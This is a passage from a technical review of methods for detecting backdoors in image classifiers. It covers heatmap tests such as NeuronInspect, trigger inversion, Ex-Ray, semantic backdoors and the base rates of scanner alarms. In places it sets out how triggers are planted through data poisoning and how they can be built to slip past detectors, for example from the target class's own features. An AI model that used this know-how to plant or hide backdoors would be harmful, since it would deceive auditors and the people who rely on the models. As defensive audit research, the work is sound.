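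The account also predicts that changing the weights in the upper layers will affect the map if too few units stay active to rebuild the image. Random weights leave enough units active, but when Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in those layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content. Clipped maps therefore respond to some changes in the upper layers, although Sixt and colleagues' theory would suggest that they respond to none.

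If this explanation is right, guided backpropagation is unlikely to find a dormant trigger, since a clean image contains no information about the trigger.

### The consequence for NeuronInspect

How much this affects NeuronInspect depends on where it clips negative values. If it clips only the finished gradient heatmap, the map still depends on the class. If it clips at every ReLU, as Huang and colleagues' description suggests, the maps of all classes may be nearly the same. Sarpong and Commey list modified backward rules among the hidden choices that lead to known failures.

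In the toy model with a single ReLU, Zeiler and Fergus's rule revealed a trigger that the ordinary gradient missed. But that model had only one path from the trigger, and it led only to the target class. Suppose a unit near the pixels detects the trigger and feeds two later units, each with weight 1. Those two units have weights of 3 and 3 for the target class, and 3 and −3 for an ordinary class. If all the units are on, the gradient at the detecting unit is 6 for the target class and 0 for the ordinary class. Zeiler and Fergus's rule clips negative values to zero on the way back, which changes these to 6 and 3. The ordinary class's map then highlights the trigger too, although the trigger has no effect on that class's logit. With many such layers, clipping could make the trigger's location bright in every class's map, so that no class would stand out.

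In the original results, NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all 20 road-sign models with patch triggers, which would be very unlikely if its maps completely ignored the class. The differences between the maps may still have been small, because the anomaly index divides by the typical spread between classes and so magnifies small differences. This helps detection only if the trigger causes those differences. If TrojanZoo's version clips at every layer, that could be one reason its target classes looked like random ones.

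### A check for the auditor

An auditor can check whether her heatmaps depend on the class without computing any new ones. For each clean image, she should measure the similarity between the centred-logit maps of every pair of classes, for example with a rank correlation that keeps the signs. With 43 road-sign classes, there are 903 pairs per image. If the typical similarity is close to 1, the maps contain very little information about the class.

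Low similarity between the maps of different classes is not enough to show that the class affects the map, since noise would also produce it. To check, the auditor can add faint noise to an image and compare the maps of the same class before and after. If their similarity is 0.9, while maps of different classes have a similarity of 0.4, the class clearly affects the map. If both similarities are about 0.4, most of the variation is noise, and she should average the maps over a larger number of noisy copies before looking for outliers.

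She can then test the whole detector by replacing the last layer's weights in a copy of the model with random ones of the same typical size, running the detector, and recording the highest anomaly index. After repeating this a hundred times, she knows what indices the method produces when the class weights contain nothing learned. If the real model's highest index is no larger than usual for the random copies, that index is not evidence of a backdoor. A larger index is only a reason to look further, because ordinary training can also produce an outlying class.

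### Grading heatmaps with a planted trigger

Backdoors can also help evaluate heatmaps. Nobody knows exactly which pixels a heatmap should highlight in an ordinary photograph. But if a planted trigger causes the network's answer, the heatmap of that answer should highlight the trigger, and the experimenter knows where the trigger is.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used this idea in *What Do You See?* to grade seven methods on 36 backdoored ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers used the VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. Half had one target class and a grey square trigger with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The other half had eight target classes and smaller triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. In each half, some models had triggers in the bottom right corner and others had them in random positions.

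For each of 100 test images with a trigger, Lin and colleagues drew the smallest box around the edges of the highlighted area. They then computed two main scores:

- The overlap is the area shared by this box and the trigger's own box, divided by the area that the two cover together.
- The recovery rate is the share of images that the network classifies correctly after the pixels inside the detected box return to their original values.

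The table gives averages of the published scores for the 18 models in each half. Feature ablation changes groups of pixels together and records the effect on the output. LIME hides random parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses.

| Method | Overlap, one target | Recovery, one target | Overlap, eight targets | Recovery, eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
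| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

None of the methods locates the triggers precisely, though measuring overlap with boxes may understate the heatmaps' accuracy. If a heatmap marks a 20×20-pixel trigger perfectly but also has one stray bright spot, the box could grow to 40×40 pixels, and the overlap would fall to 0.25.

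The recovery rate has the opposite weakness. A box around the whole image would restore every pixel and make the network as accurate as on clean images, but its overlap with a 20×20 trigger would be less than 0.01. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME uncovers the entire trigger, which may be true, but its recovery rate of 0.97 with an overlap of only 0.34 suggests that many of its boxes were too large.

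Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM do slightly better than the gradient on overlap, although both fail the randomisation test. Zheng and colleagues' account explains why. The trigger is a sharp-edged part of the image that strongly activates the network, so even a partial copy of the image is likely to include it. All of Lin and colleagues' heatmaps come from poisoned samples, so a method can do well in their test and still be unable to find the trigger from clean samples, which contain no trigger to copy and may not activate the trigger's path through the network.

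Even for poisoned samples, the planted trigger is an imperfect standard for judging heatmaps. Sun and colleagues found that a backdoored network can respond to a whole family of patches, so it may be using only part of the trigger. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, try to fix this by planting a backdoor that responds to little except the exact trigger. During training, they search for other patterns that activate the backdoor and teach the network to ignore them. According to *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), the results of comparing heatmaps with the trigger also depend on how the tester processes the heatmaps and which output she explains.

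Zheng and colleagues object that these evaluations mostly use BadNets-style patches. They computed guided heatmaps for poisoned samples and fed the heatmaps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier in place of the images. The evidence for the decision stayed much the same with BadNets and with a patch whose position varies, but it changed greatly with WaNet, which warps the image, and with an attack that uses a different trigger for every image. The triggers in the last two attacks evidently work only in combination with the rest of the image, so a heatmap that finds patches well may miss these triggers.

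Researchers could also use planted triggers to evaluate heatmaps of clean samples. Nine of Lin and colleagues' models have a single target class and a trigger that is always in the same corner. For each model, one could compute the target class's heatmap on images without the trigger and measure the share of attribution in that corner. A 60×60-pixel square covers 7% of a standard ImageNet input, so an evenly spread map would have 7% of its attribution there. Objects are usually near the centre, however, so it would be better to compare the target's share with the shares in other classes' maps and in the same class's map from a clean network. This test would not work for triggers in random positions, because there is no single place where a trace should appear.

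## Telling a backdoor from a natural shortcut

Even a heatmap that reflects the trained model perfectly may leave the auditor unsure why one class stands out. Suppose that class is "speed limit". An attacker may have planted a backdoor that targets it. The network may instead have learned a natural shortcut, such as a watermark common in photographs of speed-limit signs. Or the sign itself may look different from the others, for example because only it has a symbol in the corner, and the network is right to use that feature.

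### Three cases and some hard examples

Adding a backdoor trigger or a natural shortcut feature to an image of another class changes the model's answer, although the true class stays the same. The difference is that someone planted the backdoor on purpose, while the shortcut came from ordinary data and training. When a class merely looks different, the model relies on a feature that really belongs to that class.

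| Example | Adding the feature changes the answer for other images | The feature belongs to the class | Someone planned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker planted by poisoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Watermark that a photographer puts on all her pictures of one class | Yes | No | No |
| The same watermark, added to mislead whoever trains on the pictures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sunglasses, after an attacker relabels their wearers as one person | Yes | No | Yes |
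| Sign with a distinctive corner | Sometimes | Yes | No |

The watermark is the hardest example because the pictures and labels could be identical whether its use was innocent or malicious. If they were, the same training would produce the same model, and no heatmap or other test of the weights could distinguish accident from intention. An investigator would have to find out why the photographer used the watermark.

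The sunglasses trigger is an everyday object, but the attacker still had to teach the model the wrong label. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that such attacks are practical. Its triggers are objects that already appear in Open Images, a public photo collection, and it uses at least 200 clean and 50 poisoned images per class. The resulting models responded reliably to the triggers and lost little accuracy on clean images. Someone with the training set could find the wrong labels, but an auditor with only the weights might discover that sunglasses change the answer and mistake the backdoor for a natural shortcut.

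Natural shortcuts can also look like planted triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained normally on clean data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) distinguishes these natural backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations, which a search for triggers can also find. The perturbations also work on many inputs but need not resemble anything in ordinary data.

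### Looking for an unknown artefact

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know about it. They define a spurious signal as a feature that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to the task, and point out that recognising one takes expertise in the field. In their example, an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag.

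They used real images with artificial artefacts, so they knew what each model had learned. The images were hand X-rays in five age classes, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. Then they added the artefact to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and measured the fraction that the model now assigned to the artefact's class. This "spurious score" is essentially a backdoor's attack success rate. A model counted as relying on the artefact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all artefacts and classes were below 0.1.

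The study covered three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, made with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The second, concept activation, measures how much a class's logit depends on a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. The third, training-point ranking, lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

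Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using the similarity index SSIM, on which identical maps score 1. They treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Tag, gradient | Tag, guided | Blur, gradient | Blur, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the artefact, on images with it, against an ideal map of the artefact | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
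| That model against a normal one, on images without the artefact | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| That model against a normal one, on images with the artefact | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the tag was in the image, the heatmaps of models that relied on the tag highlighted it fairly well. The heatmaps largely missed the blur, even when it was present. They also highlighted tags that the model ignored. For the dog breeds, the gradient maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to a map showing only the tag, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

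The middle row matches the auditor's situation, since her images do not contain the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. The gradient's value of 0.37 is hard to interpret, though. The two models' maps differ considerably, but the maps of two normal models trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. When she tested only medical concepts, its results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model. Training-point ranking helped only if she happened to choose an image with the artefact and noticed that the most influential training images had it too.

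In a further experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without explanations or a warning about artefacts, the median rating was 4 for both normal models and faulty ones that relied on an artefact. Heatmaps made people a little more cautious, lowering the median to 3 for the faulty models and leaving it at 4 for the normal ones. But 3 is the middle of the scale and would hardly stop anyone from using the model. Only people who knew about the possible artefacts and used concept activation rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2.

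### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They replaced the human user with a trained classifier to find out whether explanations contain information that people overlook.

The Explainer Divergence Score measures how accurately a classifier can tell from an explanation whether a model relies on a particular artefact. For each artefact, researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 60. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, which means the classifier got no useful information from the explanations.

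The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is ideal, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D_JS

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. The trained classifiers were usually too far from ideal for this formula, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The images were computer-generated shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for integrated-gradients heatmaps of images without the artefact.

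| Artefact | dSprites, artefact's class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, artefact's class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

These results support the idea behind the heatmap test, because an artefact left a trace in the heatmap even when it was absent from the image. On 3dshapes, the trace was reliable even for classes unrelated to the artefact, although a person would see nothing odd in those heatmaps.

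Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures in the earlier study for lacking a common unit and a baseline. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the comparison without the artefact, almost the same as the 0.991 for ideal heatmaps. Scale may be part of the problem. Because SSIM includes a small constant, one of its factors rises for unrelated maps from 0.009 at a variance of 0.05 to 0.998 at a variance of 0.000001, so any two faint maps score as similar. Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.00023 between two images of random noise, so their maps were probably on a different scale.

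The two papers disagree about whether a heatmap of a clean image contains usable evidence of an unknown artefact. The answer seems to depend on who uses the heatmap. The classifier is in effect a meta-classifier with 70 reference models that rely on the same artefact, so the artefact was not really unknown, although it was absent from the image. Training the classifier on models that rely on squares and testing it on models that rely on stripes would show how much it depends on having seen the artefact before.

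### Natural triggers in TrojAI's clean models

In their analysis of TrojAI's clean models, Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent. They describe a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools, and so may label a military base with a pitch as a school. Nobody planted this error, but an adversary who learned of it could disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

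Estimates of how common such weaknesses are vary widely. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. TrojAI's evaluators counted the clean test models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified. This was 4% to 14% of clean models in most rounds, but only 2 of 72 in the second. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the 40% is close to the share of clean models that a single scanner flagged when it was allowed to find large triggers, while the evaluators counted models that several tuned detectors all misclassified.

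The misjudged models tended to have stronger adversarial training, which trains a model to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. In the fifth round, which used text classifiers, half of the misjudged models came from a single dataset out of 11. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues stress that they have not shown that these models contain natural vulnerabilities.

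The evaluators then searched directly for patches that change the answers of road-sign models from the eleventh round. Large patches worked on clean and backdoored models alike. The fairest comparison with the planted triggers used small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign. After the evaluators excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger's source or target class, no small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Black patches and random noise of the same size usually did much worse than the optimised patches, so covering part of the sign was not enough.

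This suggests that a very high success rate is a sign of a planted trigger. But TrojAI's builders designed their triggers to succeed almost every time. A real attacker might accept a 70% success rate, and that backdoor would be no stronger than some natural vulnerabilities.

The evaluators also tried to measure natural vulnerabilities without searching for patches. For a given class, they compared the error rate p on n images that have some property with the error rate p′ on n′ images that lack it:

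S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p* is the error rate over both groups. If there are 500 images in each group and the model gets 20% wrong in one and 10% in the other, S is 4.4, which is very unlikely to be chance. On a classifier of satellite images, military sites photographed between 8 and 9 o'clock had a score of −14.3, compared with those taken at other times.

The difference is too large to be chance, even though the evaluators tried many time windows. But the hour may not be the cause, because sites photographed at that time might be mostly in countries whose bases are easier to recognise. The calculation treats the hour, location, month and cloud cover as independent, which Reese and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. They did not test whether models with extreme scores cause more false alarms, leaving that to later work.

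### Comparing a trigger with its target class

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, try to separate planted triggers from natural ones. They start from the idea that a natural trigger uses features that already distinguish the target class from the victim class, the class whose images the trigger changes. A planted trigger usually uses something else. Their program, Ex-Ray, works in four steps:

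1. Use an existing scanner to find a trigger that moves images of victim class V to target class T.
2. At an inner layer, find the smallest set of feature maps that, when swapped between clean images of V and T, also swaps the model's answers. Call this set M₁.
3. Find a second set, M₂, in the same way from images of V with and without the trigger.
4. Accept the trigger as natural if M₁ and M₂ overlap enough. If any trigger fails, flag the model.

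To state the second step exactly, let g be the part of the network up to the chosen layer and h the rest. For images x_V and x_T, the mask M must satisfy

h(M · g(x_V) + (1 − M) · g(x_T)) = V

h((1 − M) · g(x_V) + M · g(x_T)) = T

and be as small as possible. Each entry of M lies between 0 and 1, so the program can also mix two feature maps. The sets overlap enough if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

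For example, let M₁ be (1, 0.5, 0, 0). If M₂ is (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0), the overlap is 1.3 and the threshold is 1.04, so the trigger counts as natural. If M₂ is (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.4), the overlap is 0.1 and the threshold is 1.12, so Ex-Ray flags the model unless a further check clears the trigger. To pass that check, each mask must be able to replace the other and still swap the answers on at least 80% of images.

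Swapping in both directions matters because a trigger can work by hiding features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target. In one clean TrojAI model, masks computed only to turn V into T had just one feature map in common, so a natural trigger would have looked planted. The symmetric masks overlapped much more.

Liu and colleagues ran Ex-Ray on the triggers found by ABS, a scanner that looks for neurons linked to a single class. False alarms fell sharply for TrojAI models with patch triggers.

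| Round | Backdoored models caught, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |

Ex-Ray cut false alarms by 78% to 91%, but it also discarded 15% to 23% of the backdoors that ABS had detected. Attributions could produce much of the same improvement. When Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients to select the important neurons and compared those neurons' activity, 29 false alarms and 172 correct detections remained in round 2.

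They also tested NeuronInspect on CIFAR-10 models with two complex triggers, a second object in the picture and a reflection. Even with its threshold chosen afterwards to give the best result, it caught only 4 of 20 models with the object trigger and 2 of 20 with the reflection trigger, with no false alarms on 20 clean models. ABS with Ex-Ray caught 17 and 18, with three and four false alarms.

Ex-Ray's result depends on what the auditor's clean images contain. Suppose a model relies on a photographer's watermark to recognize a class. If the auditor's pictures of that class come from the same photographer, the watermark is one of the differences between the classes, and Ex-Ray should classify the trigger as natural. If she takes her own pictures, they have no watermark, and Ex-Ray may flag the same model. The test compares the trigger with her images of the target class, which gives only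 indirect evidence of whether someone planted it.

An attacker can exploit this by building the trigger from features of the target class. Liu and colleagues planted pieces of a dog picture as triggers for the class "dog". Ex-Ray detected all the backdoored models with triggers of 80 or 120 pixels, but only half of those with 200-pixel triggers, which cover about a fifth of the image. They argue that a 200-pixel trigger is hardly a meaningful attack, because it also changed 70% of answers in clean models. Such a trigger uses a natural shortcut as well as a planted backdoor, so a buyer would have reason to worry about the clean models too.

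### Semantic backdoors

To plant a semantic backdoor, an attacker adds ordinary pictures of something else, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes, to one class of the training data. These pictures have no added pattern for a scanner to reconstruct. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) write the poisoned training set as D ∪ B, where D is the original data and every image in B has the target label. In their tests, B was either a group of CIFAR-100 classes added to one CIFAR-10 class, or one ImageNet class added to a class of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

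Clean models can have unintended backdoors of this kind, because a classifier must assign a class even to a type of object it has never seen. Berta and colleagues found that clean models assigned many images of such objects to some classes and very few to others. An unusual class is therefore not enough to show that a model was attacked.

Their detector relies on comparison instead. A consumer protection authority supplies the training data and knows the training recipe. It trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models itself, then has the provider train one. It gives the same images to two models and computes the cosine distance between their logits for each image:

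d = 1 − (z¹ · z²) / (‖z¹‖ ‖z²‖)

The distance between the models is the standard deviation of d over all the images. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority sets the threshold using its own 28 models.

Berta and colleagues report the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. With clean test images and ordinarily trained models, their method reached 0.86 on both datasets, or about two errors in 28 models. It reached 1.00 when both sides used moderate adversarial training. On Imagenette, Ex-Ray never exceeded 0.21, or about 17 correct out of 28. A heatmap test would probably do poorly too, because a green car has no fixed place in the image.

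The comparison can also help separate natural shortcuts from planted backdoors, though Berta and colleagues did not design it for that. If a watermark in the authority's own data causes a shortcut, the authority's clean reference models should learn the shortcut too, so it should add little to the distance. A backdoor that the provider adds appears only in the delivered model.

### Intent and risk

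A flagged class is weak evidence of intent, because a shortcut or an ordinary difference between classes can produce the same heatmap. A trigger that works on nearly every image and shares no features with its target class makes an attack more likely. A marked difference from models trained honestly on the same data is better evidence, since it rules out shortcuts that come from that data. Even then, the provider may have changed the training procedure for an innocent reason, or someone may have poisoned the data before the buyer sent it. Finding out who did what requires records from outside the model, such as the training set, its sources and the training logs.

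An auditor can learn little about risk from a flag until she has a specific feature to test. She can then add the feature to clean images of other classes and measure how often the answer changes, as she would for a trigger. If the speed-limit class stands out because of a watermark that changes 60% of answers, anyone who discovers this can exploit it, whether or not an attacker put it there. A natural shortcut can also do harm without an attacker, for example when a model that relies on one hospital's tag is used on X-rays from another hospital. If the auditor finds no feature that changes the answers, the flagged class may be harmless, or her search may have missed a trigger.

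A trigger's origin still affects how well a remedy works. Liu and colleagues tried to repair five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models by teaching them to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found. The repair increased the average size of the smallest working trigger from 19 to 97 pixels for planted triggers, but only from 26 to 60 for natural ones, and it lowered accuracy more in the clean models. If an honest provider retrained the model, that would remove a backdoor planted by the first provider, but a shortcut in the buyer's own photographs would probably come back.

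## Using heatmaps in a model audit

An auditor who finds an unusual class still has to decide whether to accept the model. She can study the heatmaps herself or leave the judgement to a program, but either way she needs to know how often an alarm will be wrong.

### What people see in heatmaps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether people can recognise a faulty model from its heatmaps. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of the participants had experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and the heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was for customers.

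The models sorted pictures of dogs into ten breeds. One model was normal, one had random weights in its last layer, one was trained with random labels, and one was trained on pictures in which each breed always had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. In the fifth case, the normal model classified breeds that were not in its training data.

People firmly rejected the models with random labels or a random last layer, and the model tested on unknown breeds, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. An auditor would not see such errors from a backdoored model. The model that relied on backgrounds is more like a backdoored one, and people's ratings of it depended on the type of heatmap.

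| Average rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With integrated gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one. With the other two methods, they rated it much lower, although some still recommended the faulty model. The participants had an advantage over an auditor because the background was visible in every picture.

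In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) first tested heatmaps without human readers. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four triggers were patches of 64 by 64 pixels, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. The team computed 16 kinds of heatmap for 100 images that contained a patch trigger, and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's location. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector.

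Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, both on this network and on a VGG-19 with the same patches. The gradient, LIME and three other methods beat it slightly on average. The measure is rather strict, since the patch covers 8% of the image and a heatmap that marks only a quarter of the patch has a correlation of just 0.48, even if the network uses only that quarter. Occlusion tends to mark solid blocks, which may have helped its score. Still, all these methods were run on images containing the trigger, and most did no better than the edge detector, which does not use the model.

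Casper and colleagues argue that methods tied to a set of images cannot reveal a trojan unless the images contain the trigger. This claim is too strong, because the Explainer Divergence Score experiments used heatmaps to detect an artefact that was absent from the images, though only with a classifier trained on 140 models. The claim is still a fair warning to anyone who plans to judge heatmaps by eye.

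The study then tested methods that create pictures of the trigger from the model itself. In a survey, 1,000 people saw these pictures and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. With the best method, participants picked correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method revealed the style triggers.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition on the same network, in which an entry by Jieun Yun's team set a new record. According to Reese and colleagues, the entry with the second-highest recognition rate led people to the right patch 59% of the time and the right object 63% of the time, averaged over four triggers each. For the four styles, the average was 12.5%, the same as guessing.

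The network also contained four trojans with secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and *TextCAVs* (2024) identified all four. *TextCAVs* measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names in words. Its automated search selected concepts that mattered to the trojaned network but not to a clean one, so it required a clean reference model. None of the featured entries relied on pixel heatmaps. The competitors showed that people can identify a trigger, but they all knew that the network had trojans, so their success doesn't show that people can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

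### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or 1.8%, have a backdoor.

In general, if r is the share of models with a backdoor, t the share of those that the test catches, and f the share of clean models that it flags, the probability that an alarm is right is

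r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

The table applies this formula to the imaginary test and to two fast scanners from 2026. DFBScanner, introduced in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, caught 97.17% of backdoored models and flagged 0.95% of clean ones. HTell, the scanner in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, caught 99.03% of backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of clean ones.

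| Share of models with a backdoor | Imaginary test | DFBScanner | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 51% | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 92% | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 98% |

Many benchmarks resemble the last row, because about half of their models have backdoors. Nobody knows what share of models in use have them. It may be well below 1 in 1,000 for models from a trusted provider and much higher for those from an anonymous account.

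If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, HTell's alarms are right only half as often as DFBScanner's, although HTell catches more backdoors. When backdoors are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. For half of the imaginary test's alarms to be right, it could flag no more than 0.09% of clean models. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, its developers would have to test about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. HTell's benchmark had just over 700.

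NeuronInspect is further from this target. The calculation for independent normal scores suggests that it flags 21% of clean ten-class models. At that rate, fewer than one in 200 of its alarms would be correct, even if it detected every backdoor.

A pass from the imaginary test lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, provided that attackers use backdoors like those on which the developers measured the 90% detection rate.

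### Screening, trigger inversion and a behavioural test

If only 2% of flagged models are backdoored, a flag doesn't justify rejecting a model, but it can justify testing it further. Suppose a platform has 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored. The hypothetical test would flag nine of the ten and about 500 clean models. At 50 seconds per model, which is about what NeuronInspect needs, screening them all would take six days on one graphics card. Running trigger inversion on the flagged models would take another 11 days at half an hour per model, the time Neural Cleanse took in TrojanZoo. Running it on all 10,000 would take 208 days.

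The number of remaining false alarms depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes. On TrojAI's second round, the scanner ABS combined with Ex-Ray caught 72% of backdoored models and flagged 3.4% of clean ones. If it does equally well on the models flagged by the first test, about six of the nine backdoored models and 17 of the 500 clean ones remain, so 27% of the final alarms are correct. But a natural shortcut could trigger both tests. In the worst case, every clean model that would fail the second test has already failed the first. About 340 clean models then remain, and the alarms are correct no more often than before.

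The screening also misses one in ten backdoored models, and the audit does not catch them later. That may be acceptable for a platform, but not for a buyer with one model that will control a car. That buyer should run trigger inversion regardless of the heatmap results.

Heatmaps may save an auditor time by suggesting which classes to search first. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* states that Neural Cleanse takes more than eight days for a model with 250 classes, or about 46 minutes per class. If the heatmap test ranks the backdoor's target class among the ten most suspicious, she will finish searching it within eight hours. If the ranking is random, as TrojanZoo's results suggest it could be, she loses little, because she can search the other classes afterwards. She has to search some of them anyway to compare the sizes of the recovered triggers.

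The last step is to find out what the recovered trigger does. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, build their whole detector around this question. Their auditor has a few clean images and one model, which she can run but not inspect. She chooses a general kind of trigger, such as a patch, a blended image, a filter or a warp, and searches for one with a high attack success rate:

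1. Start with a random trigger of the chosen kind.
2. Make a small random change. For a patch, this could be a new pixel value, shape or position.
3. Compare the success rates of the old and new triggers on a small batch of clean images.
4. Keep the change if it helps. Sometimes keep a harmful change too, but less and less often, so that the search does not get stuck early.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds. If the final trigger works well enough, treat the model as backdoored.

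The ordinary success rate is a poor guide for this search because a slightly better trigger often changes no answers. Popovic and colleagues use a smoothed version that rises even with small improvements. They report nearly perfect detection across many attacks, but the auditor must think of the right kind of trigger in advance.

The auditor should measure the final success rate on clean images not used in the search. Success on 29 of 30 such images is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 99%. She should also leave out images of the target class, which Popovic and colleagues include. As a control, she can paste random noise of the same size onto the same images, and repeat the search for other classes.

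A fixed cut-off for the success rate would be risky. Popovic and colleagues note that most attacks aim for at least 95%, but the object triggers that Casper and colleagues planted worked on only 31% to 43% of images. Some natural triggers in clean models may work more often than these. Either a planted or a natural trigger can be reason enough to reject a model.

### What the audit report should record

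Someone who reads the audit later must be able to repeat it and to see which attacks it could have missed.

| Item | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Clean samples | Number per class, source, and which images the auditor kept for the behavioural test |
| Attribution method | Output explained, any centring of the logits, baseline or noise, scaling, and where the program clips negative values |
| Threshold | Exact formula, number of classes, false-alarm rate on clean models, and the highest index a class could have reached |
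| Reference models | Number, architecture, training data, and whether the auditor used them to choose settings |
| Follow-up | Inversion method, recovered triggers, their success rates, and the controls |
| Triggers not covered | For example filters, warps, triggers for one source class, semantic backdoors and weak triggers |

The last row matters most to a reader who sees only that a model passed. "No patch of up to 14 by 14 pixels changed more than 30% of answers" is more useful to her than "No backdoor found", which leaves out the patch sizes tested and the threshold for passing.

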